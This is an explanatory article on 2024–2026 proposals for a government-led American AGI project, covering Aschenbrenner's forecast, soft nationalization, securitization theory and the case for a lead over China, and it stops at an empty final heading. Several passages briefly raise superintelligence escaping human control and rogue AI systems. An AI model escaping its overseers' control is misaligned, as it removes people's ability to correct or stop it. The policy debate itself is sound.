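# Proposals for a government-led American AGI project, 2024–2026

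## What a national AGI project is, and the ideas behind the debate

A national AGI project is a government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The government may own the companies that do the work or hire them. The idea of an American project spread in 2024, when private companies were building the most capable systems with little direction from Washington. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, and in November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a program. Critics replied that such a project would be impractical or would push China into the race its supporters wanted to win.

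Explanations of why a government would want an AGI project often use two other terms. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability once AI systems do the research that improves AI. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) gives two reasons to expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. First, a machine with human-level understanding would keep the advantages computers already have, so even one that read only as well as a high-school student could memorize all of Wikipedia. Second, it could work on improving itself. The second reason matters most for rivalry between states, because self-improvement could turn a small lead (the calendar time by which one country's best AI is ahead of a rival's) into an enormous gap in power.

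A rival can also catch up by stealing a trained AI model. The model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. This is why these texts give so much space to espionage. In *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner suggests that security alone is reason enough for a government project, because no private company could hold off Chinese intelligence by itself.

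Most of the writers who favor or forecast a project are "safety-adjacent," meaning that they have worked in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, or share its premise that superintelligence could escape human control. Aschenbrenner, for example, worries about rogue superintelligence and wants a lead over China partly to have time for safety work. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is an exception. Congress set it up to report on what trade with China means for national security, and it became interested in AGI through that work. The commission and Aschenbrenner both call for a Manhattan Project, but they may agree about China and still disagree about what is dangerous in the technology.

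### Degrees of government control

Nationalization usually means that a state takes private companies into public ownership. Cheng (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, calls this "total nationalization" and thinks it unlikely in AI, partly because the companies are so large. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion on the stock market, and the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $3 trillion. Their AI laboratories are also closely integrated with the rest of the business, lawsuits would follow any seizure, and policymakers who credit private competition for America's lead would hesitate to end it. Cheng instead expects "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control piece by piece, using whatever powers a given threat seems to call for. *Soft Nationalization* lists thirteen sets of these powers, many with an American precedent.

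| Degree of control | What the government does | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Requires reports on large training runs, inspects laboratories, stations officials inside them | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Permission | Licenses development, approves training runs or customers in advance | Drug approval, arms-export licenses |
| Contract and partnership | Buys particular systems or develops them jointly with a company | Palantir's contracts, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works |
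| Management | Sits on a joint committee, appoints directors or executives | The War Industries Board, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
| Absorption | Moves laboratories or key teams into a federal agency | None offered |

The first two rows of the table cover regulation, which requires a company to disclose information or refrain from certain activities but lets it choose what to build. A national project begins further down the table, where officials set the goal and the timetable. Buying one system from a company doesn't meet that standard, but hiring a contractor to build AGI on the government's schedule does, even if the contractor's shareholders keep full ownership. The boundary is hazy, and Cheng acknowledges that the line between regulation and nationalization is hazy in general.

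The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, lists similar measures in the order Washington would probably adopt them. Officials would first demand to see what the laboratories are doing, then require government approval for some training runs and releases. The next steps would be classified development, secure facilities and government priority over chips and power. The government would take outright ownership only in a crisis or if everything else had failed. On this view, legal ownership matters less than who holds the model, who may use it and who decides whether to release it.

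Cheng offers soft nationalization as a correction to Aschenbrenner, whom Cheng reads, not quite fairly, as expecting the government to consolidate and nationalize all frontier research. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the project need not look like literal nationalization. He compares the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagines a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and government that the firms join more or less voluntarily. In a footnote he calls this more private than any earlier arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. The two really disagree about whether the leading laboratories will merge. Aschenbrenner expects them to combine, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site, while Cheng expects separate companies under tightening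 control.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

Nearly everyone cites the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, as a precedent. Aschenbrenner uses its beginnings to argue that governments act late and then all at once. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the possibility of a bomb well before most of his colleagues, who mocked his pleas for secrecy. In 1939 he drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. The government then formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium but did little else. Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money, and Szilard believed that official delays set the project back at least a year. According to *Situational Awareness*, the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full effort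 began only in December 1941.

Congress paid for the work without knowing what it was. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know, and thinks a new project should not repeat this; he would have the Senate confirm its key officials. (The secrecy had a few gaps. In 1944 the War Department told a handful of congressional leaders the purpose, because it needed their help to keep the money coming.)

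How the Manhattan Project ended is as relevant to the debate as how it began. Fear of a German bomb had motivated Szilard and many of the other scientists. By the end of 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies had found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. One case proves little, and the war in the Pacific was a new reason to continue. Still, the scientists had started in order to beat a rival, and the program did not stop when that rival turned out to be far behind. Anyone who promises that a national AGI project will slow down once it is safely ahead has to explain why it wouldn't continue as the Manhattan Project did.

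Levin and Maas argue that massive funding and strategic urgency would make an AGI effort a Manhattan Project. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of American GDP, a share equal to roughly $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas wrote. By comparison, the Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build. An AGI effort of this kind could span many sites, or consist of secret support for private companies.

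Levin and Maas argue that money helps only once researchers know how to divide the problem into parts that separate teams can work on at once. In 1932 nobody could yet divide the work of building a nuclear bomb into parts such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, so the American government could have spent 40% of GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Levin and Maas call the later stage, when researchers know the parts and the remaining work is engineering, a "runway." A government that comes to believe it is on the runway suddenly has a reason to move as fast as it can, and may just as suddenly lose interest in international cooperation.

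Levin and Maas's 2020 argument about timing holds up well, but their argument about money does not. They assumed that private companies could not afford a sprint to AGI, and because no AI laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget, they inferred that nobody thought such a sprint would soon be possible. In 2024 Cheng put private funding in frontier AI at more than $1 trillion, which is more than $100 billion a year even if spread over a decade. A government project would therefore have to contribute something besides money, and Aschenbrenner's case for one rests on secrecy, coordination among the laboratories and a proper chain of command.

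### Securitization

Calling for a Manhattan Project also settles what kind of problem AGI is, since no one proposes a Manhattan Project for a question of product safety. Scholars of international relations have a theory of how an issue changes category in this way. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main book of the "Copenhagen School." Their term is securitization: presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Terrorism after September 11, 2001 is the example in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), and the steps go like this:

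1. Someone with authority speaks. In 2001 this was above all the American president.
2. The speaker names a threat and something whose survival is at stake, which the theory calls the referent object. Here the threat was terrorism and the referent object was the nation.
3. An audience accepts the claim or rejects it. Congress and the public accepted it.
4. Extraordinary measures follow, in this case mass surveillance, limits on civil rights and war.

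Traffic accidents kill far more people every year than terrorists do, and governments respond to them with speed limits and seat belts. The number of deaths does not explain why governments treat the two differently. Under the theory, the speech explains the difference because it is an act as well as a description, much as saying "I do" at a wedding makes a marriage.

A speaker who stops at the second step has made only a "securitizing move." Baele and Thomson explain in *Securitization Theory* that such moves can fail, for instance when the setting is unfavorable or the speaker lacks legitimacy. Later scholars also thought the original account put too much weight on speeches. Fences, shared databases and new agencies can turn an issue into a security matter without anyone announcing it. This point is useful for AI, where a defense contract may do more than an essay to make the technology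 a security matter.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, describe American AI governance as mostly managing harms in particular applications, with wide room for companies to regulate themselves. A crash program would be a sharp break with this ordinary politics. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that the break would come most easily with systems few people have experienced, such as secret military ones, because people who use a technology at work can check frightening claims against their own experience. By this reasoning, a government that moves advanced AI into classified programs makes its own warnings harder to contradict, though this is a plausible deduction from the theory rather than a measured result.

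Saying that someone is securitizing AI leaves open whether the danger is real. Securitization theory is about how people come to treat something as a matter of survival, and what is lost when they do. The Copenhagen School is generally wary of emergency treatment because it cuts debate short and concentrates power. Critical Legal Thinking reports that some critics disagree, arguing that a danger like climate change is grave enough to deserve it. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can make the same argument about AI.

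The referent object, or the thing to be protected, need not be a country. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver introduced the term "macrosecuritization" for securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilization or all of humanity. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines their four candidates: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the global war on terror. An appeal on this scale can combine many local fears into a larger one, as the Cold War did when it overrode separate security concerns across Asia.

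An international declaration of emergency is harder to act on than a national one. National laws give officials extra powers in an emergency. An international declaration of a climate emergency mostly records that a threat exists, and other governments still have to be willing to act. Vuori notes that climate change was for a long time a global political issue without being securitized; even as the language grew more apocalyptic, the proposed measures stayed largely within regular politics.

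Buzan and Wæver distinguish several ways of claiming to speak for everyone, two of which are easy to confuse in writing about AI. A speaker can warn of a physical threat to all people, such as nuclear war, or defend an ideology that supposedly offers everyone the best way to live. Vuori gives Marxism and Christianity as examples of such ideologies. Either speaker can sincerely invoke humanity, but defeating a rival power can protect an ideology, while a physical threat to everyone may remain after the rival has lost.

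In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose dissertation abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, argued that such appeals fail when great powers fear one another more than the shared danger. Successful appeals can also do harm. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who gets to define humanity and choose how to protect it, and warn that dominant powers could pass off their own interests as everyone's.

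### The main texts in order

- **June 2024.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*: forecasts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- **August 27, 2024.** Deric Cheng, *Soft Nationalization*: expects growing control over private laboratories instead of a single project.
- **October 2024.** Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, *Machines of Loving Grace*: proposes that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI.
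- **November 2024.** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, annual report to Congress: recommends a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.
- **Winter 2024–25.** Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*: argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose.
- **March 2025.** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*: warns that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance.
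- **Mid-2026.** The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*: weighs how close each government has come to taking control.

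## Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He had worked there on the "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The usual way of training a model to behave depends on people rating its answers, which they can't do if the answer is, for example, a million lines of code they don't understand. Before OpenAI, he studied economics at Columbia and worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022. When the essays came out, he was starting Situational Awareness LP, a fund that invests in companies likely to profit from AI. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to a *Fortune* profile (Goldman 2025).

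Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he lost his job. The company said he had leaked internal information. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that accompanied the essays, Aschenbrenner said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He had also sent board members a memo about the company's poor security, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI denied that his complaints about security led to his departure. Aschenbrenner said the company also objected to his telling someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project.

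So Aschenbrenner held his two main views, that the laboratories are insecure and that the government will step in, before the firing gave him a grievance. But he is a party to the dispute over laboratory security, and his fund gains when investors come to share his expectations. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who worry about extinction from AI "basically think he sold out."

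### The timetable

"The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, has roughly this sequence:

- **2025/26:** AI makes its next truly shocking jumps, after those of 2023. Models outdo PhDs at raw problem-solving, and big technology companies earn more than $100 billion a year from AI.
- **2026/27:** Officials become frightened, and people in the Pentagon and Congress ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
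- **2027/28:** AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work. The government project gets under way.
- **2028/29:** The intelligence explosion begins.
- **2030:** Superintelligence exists.

The dates are loose. At one point Aschenbrenner has the project under way by "late 26/27/28," a window of more than two years.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to act as scientists and executives form a consensus, which happens as predictions turn into visible results. A frightening event would speed this up, such as an AI system helping a novice make a biological weapon or hack critical infrastructure, or the government discovering that Chinese spies have been inside the laboratories for years. He compares this to the response to Covid. In late February 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down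 and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, remembers Covid differently. The government acted too late, after people had begun calling off events on their own, and then handled testing and vaccine distribution badly. Mowshowitz thinks that if officials were equally late about AGI on Aschenbrenner's timetable, they would find that they were no longer in charge. A laboratory might also help keep them unaware by using its first automated researchers only for AI research, out of sight, until nobody could respond in time. Patel suggested this in the interview, and Aschenbrenner answered that the change would be more gradual. Covid is decent evidence that Washington can move suddenly, but not that it will move early enough to run the project Aschenbrenner describes.

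### What the project would look like

In its basic form, the project would be the joint venture already described, in which the laboratories merge "voluntarily." Aschenbrenner puts the word in quotation marks because he is thinking of the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Congress would pay trillions for chips and power. He told Patel that the government might also claim the companies' computing power under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry.

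Patel cited Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to develop Covid vaccines, as a reason to leave the work to companies. He said it was the only part of the government's Covid response that worked, and that private companies had led it while the government mostly gave permission. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the government had also promised to buy the vaccines in advance, then used Warp Speed as his own model for an AI project involving all the companies. But he expects the AI companies to be merged into a single laboratory, which Warp Speed did not do with the vaccine makers.

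Aschenbrenner expected civilian products to come later, as they had at Boeing. The company built the B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, and then the B-47 and B-52, before using what it had learned to build the 707 airliner. Patel doubted that AI would follow this path. He said civilian nuclear power came about a decade after the bomb, while the civilian and military uses of superintelligence would become possible at the same time. He asked what outsiders could offer the project's members in trade if the members already had robot factories and decades of extra science. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know how the economic side would work, and that it would be "rough."

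### Espionage

*Lock Down the Labs*, a separate essay in Aschenbrenner's series, is about the danger of theft. A lab has two things worth stealing: its model weights and the technical discoveries, or "algorithmic secrets," that let it train better models on the same chips. Weights become critical once a model can automate AI research, because a country that stole such a model could start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind.

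Aschenbrenner argues that algorithmic secrets matter years sooner. He estimates that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of about 100 over four years. Stealing all of those improvements would therefore be worth as much as having a computing cluster 100 times larger. By comparison, he estimates that American export controls on chips perhaps triple what Chinese laboratories pay for computing.

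There was public evidence in 2024 that the companies could not protect their model weights or algorithmic secrets. Google DeepMind had a scale of security levels from 0 to 4, on which stopping North Korea would require about level 3 and stopping the most capable states would require level 4. According to Aschenbrenner, DeepMind admitted to being at level 0. An American indictment describes how a Google employee got AI code out of the company by pasting it into Apple Notes and saving the notes as PDFs. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

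Aschenbrenner says companies can do a good deal to protect their secrets by themselves. Quantitative trading firms, for example, keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But he argues for government control once AGI becomes the top priority of Chinese intelligence, because a government can threaten leakers with prison, vet employees far more intrusively, guard data centers like military bases and draw on the National Security Agency's expertise. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the model weights if it wanted them badly enough, and that getting the odds below 10% would more or less require a government project.

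Competition makes the problem worse. A laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security may fall behind the others, even though the country would be better off if they all accepted it. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every laboratory, but such a rule would not require them to merge or work for the government.

The government's own record is also mixed, as Aschenbrenner admits. The spying successes he lists include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from federal systems. His best historical example of secrecy involved hardly any government. In 1940, more than a year before the full American bomb effort began, Szilard nagged Fermi into withholding measurements showing that graphite could sustain a chain reaction. A German physicist mismeasured graphite soon afterward and had nothing to check the result against, so the German program turned to heavy water,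 which doomed it.

One main point of *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, is that security against states would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. This matters for anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, wants tight security partly for the sake of safety.

### Chain of command

Aschenbrenner would worry about even a perfectly secure company, because its chief executive would control the most powerful weapon in the world. He thinks such a person could overthrow the American government without the staff's help, since AI would by then have replaced most of them. Employees could also go rogue unnoticed, because the laboratories have so few internal controls. The government, by contrast, has long had the means to kill or subdue its citizens, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept it from doing so. Special corporate arrangements,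 he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested." He appears to mean November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back.

Patel objected that the same power would pass to a president. He named Donald Trump, whom he considered most likely to be president in 2025, and asked why anyone should trust Trump with superintelligence more than Altman or Dario Amodei. He said that American institutions had nearly broken several times and that dictatorship is the normal condition of mankind. He preferred several companies that keep one another in check. Aschenbrenner replied that training would cost so much that only two or three companies could compete, and that one with a six-month lead might face no check.

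Much of this disagreement depends on how fast AI advances, and Aschenbrenner expects it to advance quickly. Patel conceded that he would fear private control if one company were a year ahead on superintelligence, but said he would then be just as afraid of a president who had it. If progress were slower, he would clearly prefer private control.

Aschenbrenner's argument has a problem even if he is right about speed. If AI lets a chief executive do without employees, it would also let a president do without soldiers, and soldiers' refusal to obey illegal orders is one of the checks he relies on. In the interview he suggests training AI systems to follow the Constitution, so that they would refuse illegal orders as a general should. That might work, but companies could train their systems the same way, and the law could require it, so the proposal isn't a reason to prefer a government project.

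### Safety, speed and enforcement

Aschenbrenner doubts that companies will keep their safety promises once doing so requires major sacrifices. He told Patel that OpenAI had publicly committed 20% of its computing power to superalignment work and used the promise to recruit people, but didn't keep it because something else was always more urgent. The same could happen across the industry during an intelligence explosion. Even if the United States were far enough ahead of China to spend six months on safety, none of three competing American companies could pause for that long without losing to the other two. A merged laboratory could, provided that a lead is as valuable as Aschenbrenner thinks.

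Regulators could also order all three to stop. Aschenbrenner replies that regulation takes years, while the facts would change every week in an intelligence explosion. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay because of ambiguous signs that the next generation of AI may be unsafe, when a report arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He compares this to the fog of war, and wants a chain of command that can decide. When Patel asked whether a government project wouldn't be as bureaucratic as a regulator, Aschenbrenner mostly repeated that the situation would be like a war. He admits in *Situational Awareness* that he isn't confident a government project would be competent, and he expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" in starting one, so his remaining argument is that startups would be worse.

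Aschenbrenner's remaining reason is that once superintelligence exists, somebody would have to keep it from North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups, protect the power grid and the military from new kinds of hacking, and shut down rogue systems that escape from careless projects abroad. He asked Patel whether Amodei was going to be the one to disable Chinese data centers. The answer is surely no. But the need for a state to enforce nonproliferation doesn't show that a state must also develop the AI, since an air force carries out strikes with planes that companies designed.

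This reason does not depend on China. Patel asked whether Aschenbrenner would still want a national project if China were out of the race, and he answered that Russia, Iran and North Korea would be reason enough for strict security. He allowed that the government could have been less involved if AGI had arrived in 2005, when no country came close to American power.

### Allies and everyone else

Aschenbrenner wants two circles of countries around the American project, both modeled on arrangements from nuclear history. The inner circle would follow the Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in secret in August 1943. Under it, the United States and Britain agreed to pool their work on nuclear weapons, never to use them against each other, and to use them against anyone else only if both consented. In the superintelligence version, allies would contribute Google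 DeepMind (Britain), their part of the chip supply chain (Japan and South Korea), and their industry (other NATO members). Aschenbrenner counts these allies among the checks on American power.

The precedent is less reassuring on that point than Aschenbrenner suggests. The Quebec Agreement also gave the United States a veto over Britain's commercial and industrial uses of nuclear energy after the war. Britain was a junior partner, and its say over American weapons lasted less than five years, until the agreement expired in January 1948.

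Aschenbrenner models the outer circle on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, and on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with many countries, including some that are not democracies, and promise not to attack them with it. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on uses with military potential. He mentioned the United Arab Emirates to Patel as a country that might take such a deal. The offer is meant to reduce the incentive to race, but countries that accept it would have to trust the United States to keep its promise even though it could soon overpower all of them.

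### Whether the project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner writes twice that his main claim is "descriptive," and one of his headings calls the project inevitable. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as the project. In the broad version, the government becomes heavily involved "in some form." He told Patel that intelligence agencies would at the very least run security for the laboratories, and that the two of them were only debating what form the involvement would take. In the narrow version, the laboratories merge, the researchers move to a secure site and Congress spends trillions, all by about 2028. Most of his arguments for inevitability support the broad version, which would be true even if there were several private laboratories under strict federal security rules. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found no merger and no trillions from Congress by May 2026, though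 some of the narrow version's deadlines were still to come.

A story Patel told shows how easily people accept the broad claim. He asked policy people in Washington about nationalizing AI, and they said it is legally difficult and hasn't been done for a long time. When he asked about superintelligence, they guessed that the government would nationalize that. Aschenbrenner called this a short summary of his view. But they were guessing what would happen if everyone knew that a company had superintelligence, and didn't predict that officials would recognize it beforehand and build an organization in time.

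*The AI guys meet national security* (2024), a critique from the week after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, argues that his forecast implicitly depends on a political singularity as well as a technological one. By about 2027, the promise of AI has to become so obvious that America's polarized politics and slow permitting no longer delay the project. A trillion-dollar computing cluster needs permits, environmental approval and huge amounts of new electricity, which Aschenbrenner would get from natural gas despite climate commitments. He acknowledges that Washington is "infamously dysfunctional," but he expects fear to overcome this.

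In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) made the most direct case against Aschenbrenner's claim that a government AGI project is inevitable. Tabarrok accepts nearly everything Aschenbrenner says about the technology, including that AI will automate all cognitive work and be essential to military competition. But he points out that every tank and missile also depends on electricity, and no one ran a Manhattan Project for that. Explosives, steel, computing and the internet are also vital to armies, and the government is just a customer for these, often not the largest one.

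Tabarrok argues that a government can protect a weapon by guarding only the last few steps of making it. Anyone can buy electricity and learn how jet engines work, but nobody can build a B-2 bomber without particular engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of their supply chain. Tabarrok thinks AGI will resemble electricity, which is useful only in combination with other things, rather than a bomb, which is a weapon as soon as it exists, and cites Aschenbrenner's own evidence. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems on a test of real software engineering, but Devin, a product that added tools and instructions to a model, solved 14 to 23%. If those additions matter that much, the military can keep them secret and leave the model in private hands.

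American governments have taken over vital industries more often than Tabarrok's examples suggest. Thomas Hanna's summary, on the history site Bunk, includes the railroads, the telephones and arms makers such as Smith & Wesson in the First World War, Tennessee Electric Power during the New Deal, and hundreds of companies during and after the Second World War. Hanna's longer study, the Democracy Collaborative's *A History of Nationalization in the United States*, also counts cases in which the government took control without ownership, and Aschenbrenner's joint venture might qualify. These examples make a federal takeover in an emergency more plausible. But Tabarrok's main point still holds, because running a railroad in wartime is very different from closing off a whole field of research to keep it secret.

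In the comments on Tabarrok's post, Aaron Scher asked why it would be safe to let a rival have the model, since the rival could try to build or steal the extra parts too. Scher divided the work into developing a powerful model and fitting it into the economy. He would restrict both, but especially whichever is more expensive or easier to keep from others. Advanced chips come from few places, which favors restricting model development. He was less sure about cost. In 2024, training a model cost more than adapting it, but adapting AI to an entire economy could be very expensive.

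Aschenbrenner's forecast itself offers a further answer to Tabarrok. The software figures describe the models of early 2024, and Aschenbrenner predicts that the need for all that extra machinery will shrink. By 2027 or so, he expects a "drop-in remote worker" that can join a company much as a new employee would. A stolen model of that kind would be useful almost immediately, and the comparison with electricity would no longer hold. So Tabarrok's argument is strong for AI that needs a lot of expert help to do anything dangerous, and gets weaker as that need disappears. Even then, Aschenbrenner still faces the problem Mowshowitz raised, because officials have to notice the change before they can act on it.

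### From "will" to "should"

Aschenbrenner's essay shifts from predicting a government project to recommending one. He first predicts that the laboratories "will" merge and Congress "will" appropriate trillions. He then writes that "we will need the government," which is phrased as a forecast but is a judgment about what would be good. He combines the two when he writes that the effort "will need to be, will be, integrally a defense project." When he discusses allies, he writes about what "we should offer" other countries, and near the end he tells the researchers who are called to serve that it will be their duty.

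Reasons for the government to take control support Aschenbrenner's forecast only if officials recognize them and act on them. Espionage may prompt officials to act, because members of Congress already understand Chinese spying and would be furious to learn of it. Commercial pressure on safety is less likely to, since officials would first have to believe that superintelligence could escape human control. Aschenbrenner mostly doesn't explain why officials would be persuaded. He writes that once superintelligence is plainly a matter of national security, he is sure that his view is "how the men and women in DC will look at it."

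Aschenbrenner's forecast becomes advice most clearly when he discusses timing. If the project is inevitable, he says, "earlier seems better," because the government will need a couple of years to improve security and build a working laboratory. Patel wanted to wait for more evidence, since nationalization is hard to reverse. Aschenbrenner answered that nobody would nationalize while the situation was still unclear, and that the government would probably act too late anyway. His advice to start early depends on the project being inevitable. If it isn't, an early start could create a project that would never have existed, and critics say the forecast itself makes this more likely.

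## The argument that a lead over China buys time for safety

A national project could be a good idea even if nothing makes it inevitable. Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead is in "The Free World Must Prevail," the part of *Situational Awareness* about China. People who fear losing to China usually want AI to advance faster, while people who fear losing control of AI want it to advance more slowly. Aschenbrenner has both fears, and he argues that a country far enough ahead can afford to slow down when it matters. His argument has six premises:

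1. Superintelligence decides wars. A country that has it could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.
2. China can compete. It builds power plants faster than the United States does, and it can steal the algorithms it lacks.
3. In a close race both sides drop caution, because each fears that the other will reach superintelligence first.
4. Safety may take extra time, such as a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion.
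5. A country with a large lead can "cash in" part of it to pay for the delay.
6. Once the winner is clear, it can offer its rivals a deal: it will leave them alone and share the benefits if they accept limits on superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies need a "healthy lead," and his example is two years.

Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence that a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided bombs and better tank sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give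 as large an advantage, because AI would get through decades of weapons research in that time.

But the coalition had already built its weapons, while an AI lead would at first produce only designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to turn designs into weapons quickly, and thinks superhuman hacking might be enough by itself. Even a huge advantage may not let a country impose its will. Mateusz, in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and its later war in Iraq against far weaker opponents, none of which had nuclear weapons.

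The third premise can hold even if the first is false, because two governments that believe superintelligence decides wars will race even if they are wrong.

### How much time a lead buys

The value of a lead for safety comes down to a subtraction, with everything in months:

Margin = lead − time lost to theft or imitation − safety delay

If the United States has a 24-month lead and delays for six months, it is still 18 months ahead at the end, provided nothing leaks. With a two-month lead, China catches up two months into the delay and is four months ahead by the end. If China copies the model weights just before the delay starts, it ends up about six months ahead, however large the American lead was. This is why Aschenbrenner wants to secure the laboratories before anything else.

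Aschenbrenner gives six months only as an example and doesn't explain why the work would take that long instead of six weeks or six years. Another option he mentions is to keep going but give a large share of computing power to alignment research, the work of making AI do what its developers intend.

Ordinary safety rules would cost much less. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws that require large developers to publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results. He put the testing at about $25 million for a training run costing at least $25 billion, or 0.1% of the total. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time and delays would bring the cost closer to 1%, and he allowed another 1% for outside audits and chip tracking. On these estimates, a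 tenfold American advantage in computing power would shrink to 9.8-fold.

Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days. Rules that added 10% to the cost of training would shorten it by two to four weeks. Chip smuggling matters far more. In the projections that Astral Codex Ten cites, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much with it. Some rules might even lengthen the lead, since security that keeps an AI from escaping also keeps spies out. These estimates are a good answer to people who oppose modest regulation because of China. They don't show that America could halt for six months and stay ahead, since that is at least 30 times as long as the delay from Alexander's rules.

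The safety value of a lead also depends on how a country gets it. If the United States speeds up enough to gain 12 months on China and then pauses for 12 months, it reaches superintelligence on the same date as if it had never sped up. The pause comes when researchers have more advanced systems to study, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that developers who race spend less time at every level of capability along the way, so they learn less about safety before reaching the next one. A lead that comes from slowing China, through chip controls or better security, doesn't have this drawback.

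Faster AI progress does not add time either. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates three things that people often call a lead. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. The catch-up time is how long the rival would need to match the leader if the leader stopped. Gan's scale runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's main example, the whole scale takes 18 months at full speed, 15 for the first half and three for the second.

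By Gan's equations, a rival that stays exactly three months behind therefore trails by about 4% of the scale near the beginning and by half of it at the end. The larger gap could decide a war. But the leader still has only three months to check whether its systems are safe, and they are changing much more in each month than they were near the beginning. AI that did safety research could make each month more productive, if people could trust its work. Aschenbrenner considers it plausible that an explosion would be fast enough to make a lead of a few months decisive, but that speed would weaken his fifth premise even as it strengthened his first.

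### The gap in 2026

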